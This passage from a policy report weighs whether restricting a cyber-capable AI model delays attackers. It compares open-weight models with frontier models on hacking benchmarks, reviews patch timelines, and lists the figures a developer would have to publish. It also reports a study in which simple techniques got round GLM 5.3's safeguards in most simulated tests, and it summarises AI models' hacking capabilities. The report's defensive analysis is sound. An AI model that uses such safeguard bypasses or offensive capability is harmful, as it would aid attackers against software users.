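Recorded Future's list for 2025 shows growth instead, mostly in tools other than the expected substitutes. RedGuard rose from about 2 to 5 per cent of offensive-tool servers and took fifth place from Sliver. Ligolo and Supershell each rose from under 1 per cent to about 2. In the example of 100 servers growing to 128, these three would have gained about nine servers while Cobalt Strike lost three, so people leaving Cobalt Strike can't explain most of the growth. RedGuard and Ligolo also don't replace Cobalt Strike. Ligolo carries an intruder's traffic through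 a victim's network, and RedGuard hides a command-and-control server from scanners. An attacker who put RedGuard in front of a Cobalt Strike server might disappear from the count without having changed tools.

Havoc entered Bridewell's top ten in 2025, but its activity was strongest early in the year and then declined. AdaptixC2 is more likely than Havoc to have taken users from other tools. Bridewell found 94 AdaptixC2 servers in October 2025, 90 in November and 93 in December, while Havoc fell from 84 to 65 and Brute Ratel from 73 to 63. Bridewell started looking for AdaptixC2 only that year, so it can't say how many servers there were before. It also saw the ransomware group BlackBasta use both AdaptixC2 and Brute Ratel, and a group that keeps several tools may just be using one of them more.

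Displacement is easier to see among infostealers, programs that steal saved passwords. In May 2025 Microsoft and several law enforcement agencies seized web domains used by Lumma, the leading infostealer. Recorded Future and Bridewell both describe rivals growing as police put pressure on particular programs. But Recorded Future attributes more than 35 per cent of infostealer servers in 2025 to Lumma, while Bridewell attributes 0.6 per cent. Because their estimates differ so much, a change in one company's figures may reflect its scanning more than what attackers did.

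On this evidence, general growth and wider tracking explain more of Cobalt Strike's falling share than misuse moving to other tools does. Researchers could test this better by running the same detection rules over stored scans from 2023 to 2025 and using watermarks to separate out the known cracked copies. They could then compare the results with the tools investigators found in real intrusions.

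### The substitute for a restricted AI model

People who can't get Mythos may be able to use a rival's model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites results that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 April, about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A second company's model scored 71.4 per cent on expert hacking tasks, against 68.6 per cent for Mythos. A company that hosts a rival model can still refuse requests, so the delay before an open-weight model catches up matters more.

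AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM 5.2, which Zhipu released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. Open-weight models' lag behind the frontier had shortened from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured for models released between January and September 2025.

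GLM 5.3 followed in August. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares it with closed models on an index of cyber tests kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) estimates the delay from record scores since 2024 on twelve security benchmarks. It also cites an assessment of GLM 5.3 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

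| Measured by | Test | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 70 short tasks | GLM 5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | GLM 5.2 | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | Its own assessment | GLM 5.3 | About 4 |
| Barry | Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM 5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Lbath and colleagues | Trend across twelve benchmarks | Several | About 8 |

The delay depends partly on the skill. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Zhipu's own scores. GLM 5.3 slightly beat Mythos 5, then about two months old, on a test of finding flaws (84.5 per cent to 83.8), but trailed it on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits (54.4 per cent to 78.0). An attacker with GLM 5.3 might therefore find as many flaws as a Mythos 5 customer but turn fewer of them into working attacks.

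Anthropic tested GLM 5.3 too. According to Lbath and colleagues, it built complete exploits for flaws in a browser engine in 12 per cent of 410 attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos Preview. The difference is about eight successes and could easily be chance. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, also used simple techniques to get round GLM 5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but CAISI's estimate of about four months fits their result.

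Uneven open-weight progress also made a recent assessment misleading. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), based on tests in July, rates Moonshot's model significantly below the most recent leading models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, against 24 per cent for the previous best open-weight model, and reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, against step 28.5 for the leading American models. Zhipu reported its 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench only weeks later. Zhipu ran its own test, so the scores may not be exactly comparable, but the July assessment was soon badly out of date.

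### Forecasts from spring 2026

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it said such abilities would spread before long. In June it estimated that many other developers would have them in 6 to 12 months. GLM 5.3, the first open-weight equivalent, arrived about two months later. That is sooner than the range suggested, although the estimate was for many developers and GLM 5.3 comes from only one.

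A simple extrapolation would have done better. In late May, Epoch AI calculated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on its general index since January. Adding four months to the date of the Mythos announcement gives early August. That result was partly luck, because Epoch AI's cyber index later put GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind.

Others concluded too early that the gap had closed. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) describes the excitement in June over GLM 5.2, which seemed to match Claude Opus 4.8 as an agent. Three days later Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued about two months too early that progress in open models had overtaken the debate about restricting Mythos. CAISI judged GLM 5.2's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from the previous December, and AISI found it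 much worse than the newest models at hacking.

Forecasts of harm are harder to check. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects several from April. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz expected "chaos". In early autumn, Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April, because little had changed in the month after Zhipu published GLM 5.3's weights. By 30 October he was less sure, after researchers disclosed serious flaws in widely used software, including PHP and GitLab, in what people called "Black October".

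The calm Lambert saw doesn't refute Wiblin or Mowshowitz. They described what would happen if attackers got the model before anyone had fixed the flaws it could find, whereas GLM 5.3 came out after some defenders had used Mythos Preview for four months. Little would have happened in September whether restricting Mythos had worked or the danger had been exaggerated.

On 22 June the leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 software flaws published from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Attacks did not come faster, however. Among flaws that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of publication, the median delay stayed between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. But the 2026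 figure covers only flaws published up to mid-July, before GLM 5.3 existed, so it can't show what attackers did with that model.

### What a few months can buy

A restriction keeps attackers on a weaker model for a while. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks a model could finish was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months ahead can finish tasks about 1.8 times as long (2^(4/4.7)), and one seven months ahead about 2.8 times as long (2^(7/4.7)). Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the trend, so the advantage may have been larger in April.

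Low prices offset some of this. At advertised rates, a long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did worse, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

Different attackers also wait different lengths of time. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) separates the gap between two releases from the time a given attacker needs to get an adequate substitute. An attacker with a stolen API key for the restricted model doesn't wait at all. A small gang may wait longer than the release gap because it needs others to build a usable program around the open model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* reports its own experiment, in which an assisted system found all nine target flaws and an autonomous one found none. The assisted system took months of expert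 design, which few criminals could repeat.

Defenders need time to fix flaws and install the fixes. Four months is about 120 days. Lbath and colleagues studied 1,417 flaws that outside researchers reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a disclosure programme, and found that the median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. If Mythos Preview found a flaw in its first weeks and the software maker was typical, the fix came out at around the same time as GLM 5.3. A flaw found in June was probably still open at that point. Once a fix is out, it can take more than six months to reach 90 per cent of a company's machines. For a typical software maker, the restriction allowed roughly one round of fixes but not enough time for customers to install them.

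Teams that fixed bugs faster got more out of the time before August. In 2026, Chrome's developers took a median of 36 to 45 days to fix bugs reported by outsiders, and 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI system as the finder. They could have completed several rounds of fixes before August. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Zhipu held back GLM 5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted partners tested the model. That would have been too short even for Chrome's developers to complete a typical fix.

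The share of flaws that get fixed also depends on how they are reported. By November maintainers had fixed 25 per cent of the flaws that an outside firm checked before Anthropic reported them, and 5 per cent of those that Anthropic sent directly. They had fixed 94 per cent of the 87 flaws reported by Big Sleep, Google's AI bug-finder. Lbath and colleagues warn that these programmes differ in the software they examine and the age of their reports. Even so, paying people to check reports and write patches would probably have protected more users than another month of restriction.

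Each new model restarts the process. GLM 5.3 matched Mythos Preview, but Anthropic's customers now have Mythos 5.2. A developer can keep approved defenders a few months ahead as long as it keeps improving its models, but attackers will keep getting the abilities defenders had a few months earlier.

### What a developer would have to publish

Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of whether identity checks for AI models reduce misuse. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* proposes that anyone who claims a restriction buys time should name the groups it affects, list their substitutes, estimate how much ability the model adds, and state what protection defenders can put in place and when. Fortra's unexplained 80 per cent suggests some further requirements. To let outsiders judge a restriction, a developer would have to publish:

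- whom the restriction is meant to stop, and what each of those groups could use instead
- a starting count of misuse and later counts made with the same detection rules, alongside the total number of customers and requests
- how many banned attackers came back through new accounts or older models, or moved to another company's model
- scores on the same tests for the restricted model, its filtered public version and the best open-weight model, updated every few months and with the cost of each run
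- how many flaws defenders had found, fixed and patched on users' machines by the time an equivalent open-weight model appeared
- how many honest customers and requests it refused
- what result would lead it to loosen or end the restriction

Anthropic already publishes some of these figures. It banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse in a year, but that number could reflect rising misuse, better detection or more Claude customers. Counting earlier bans by the same rules would help tell these explanations apart.

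An outside auditor could check that the detection rules had stayed the same, since publishing them would help attackers avoid detection. Competitors would have to cooperate to track banned attackers. To find those who had moved to a private copy of GLM 5.3, investigators would have to look for traces of the model on seized computers.
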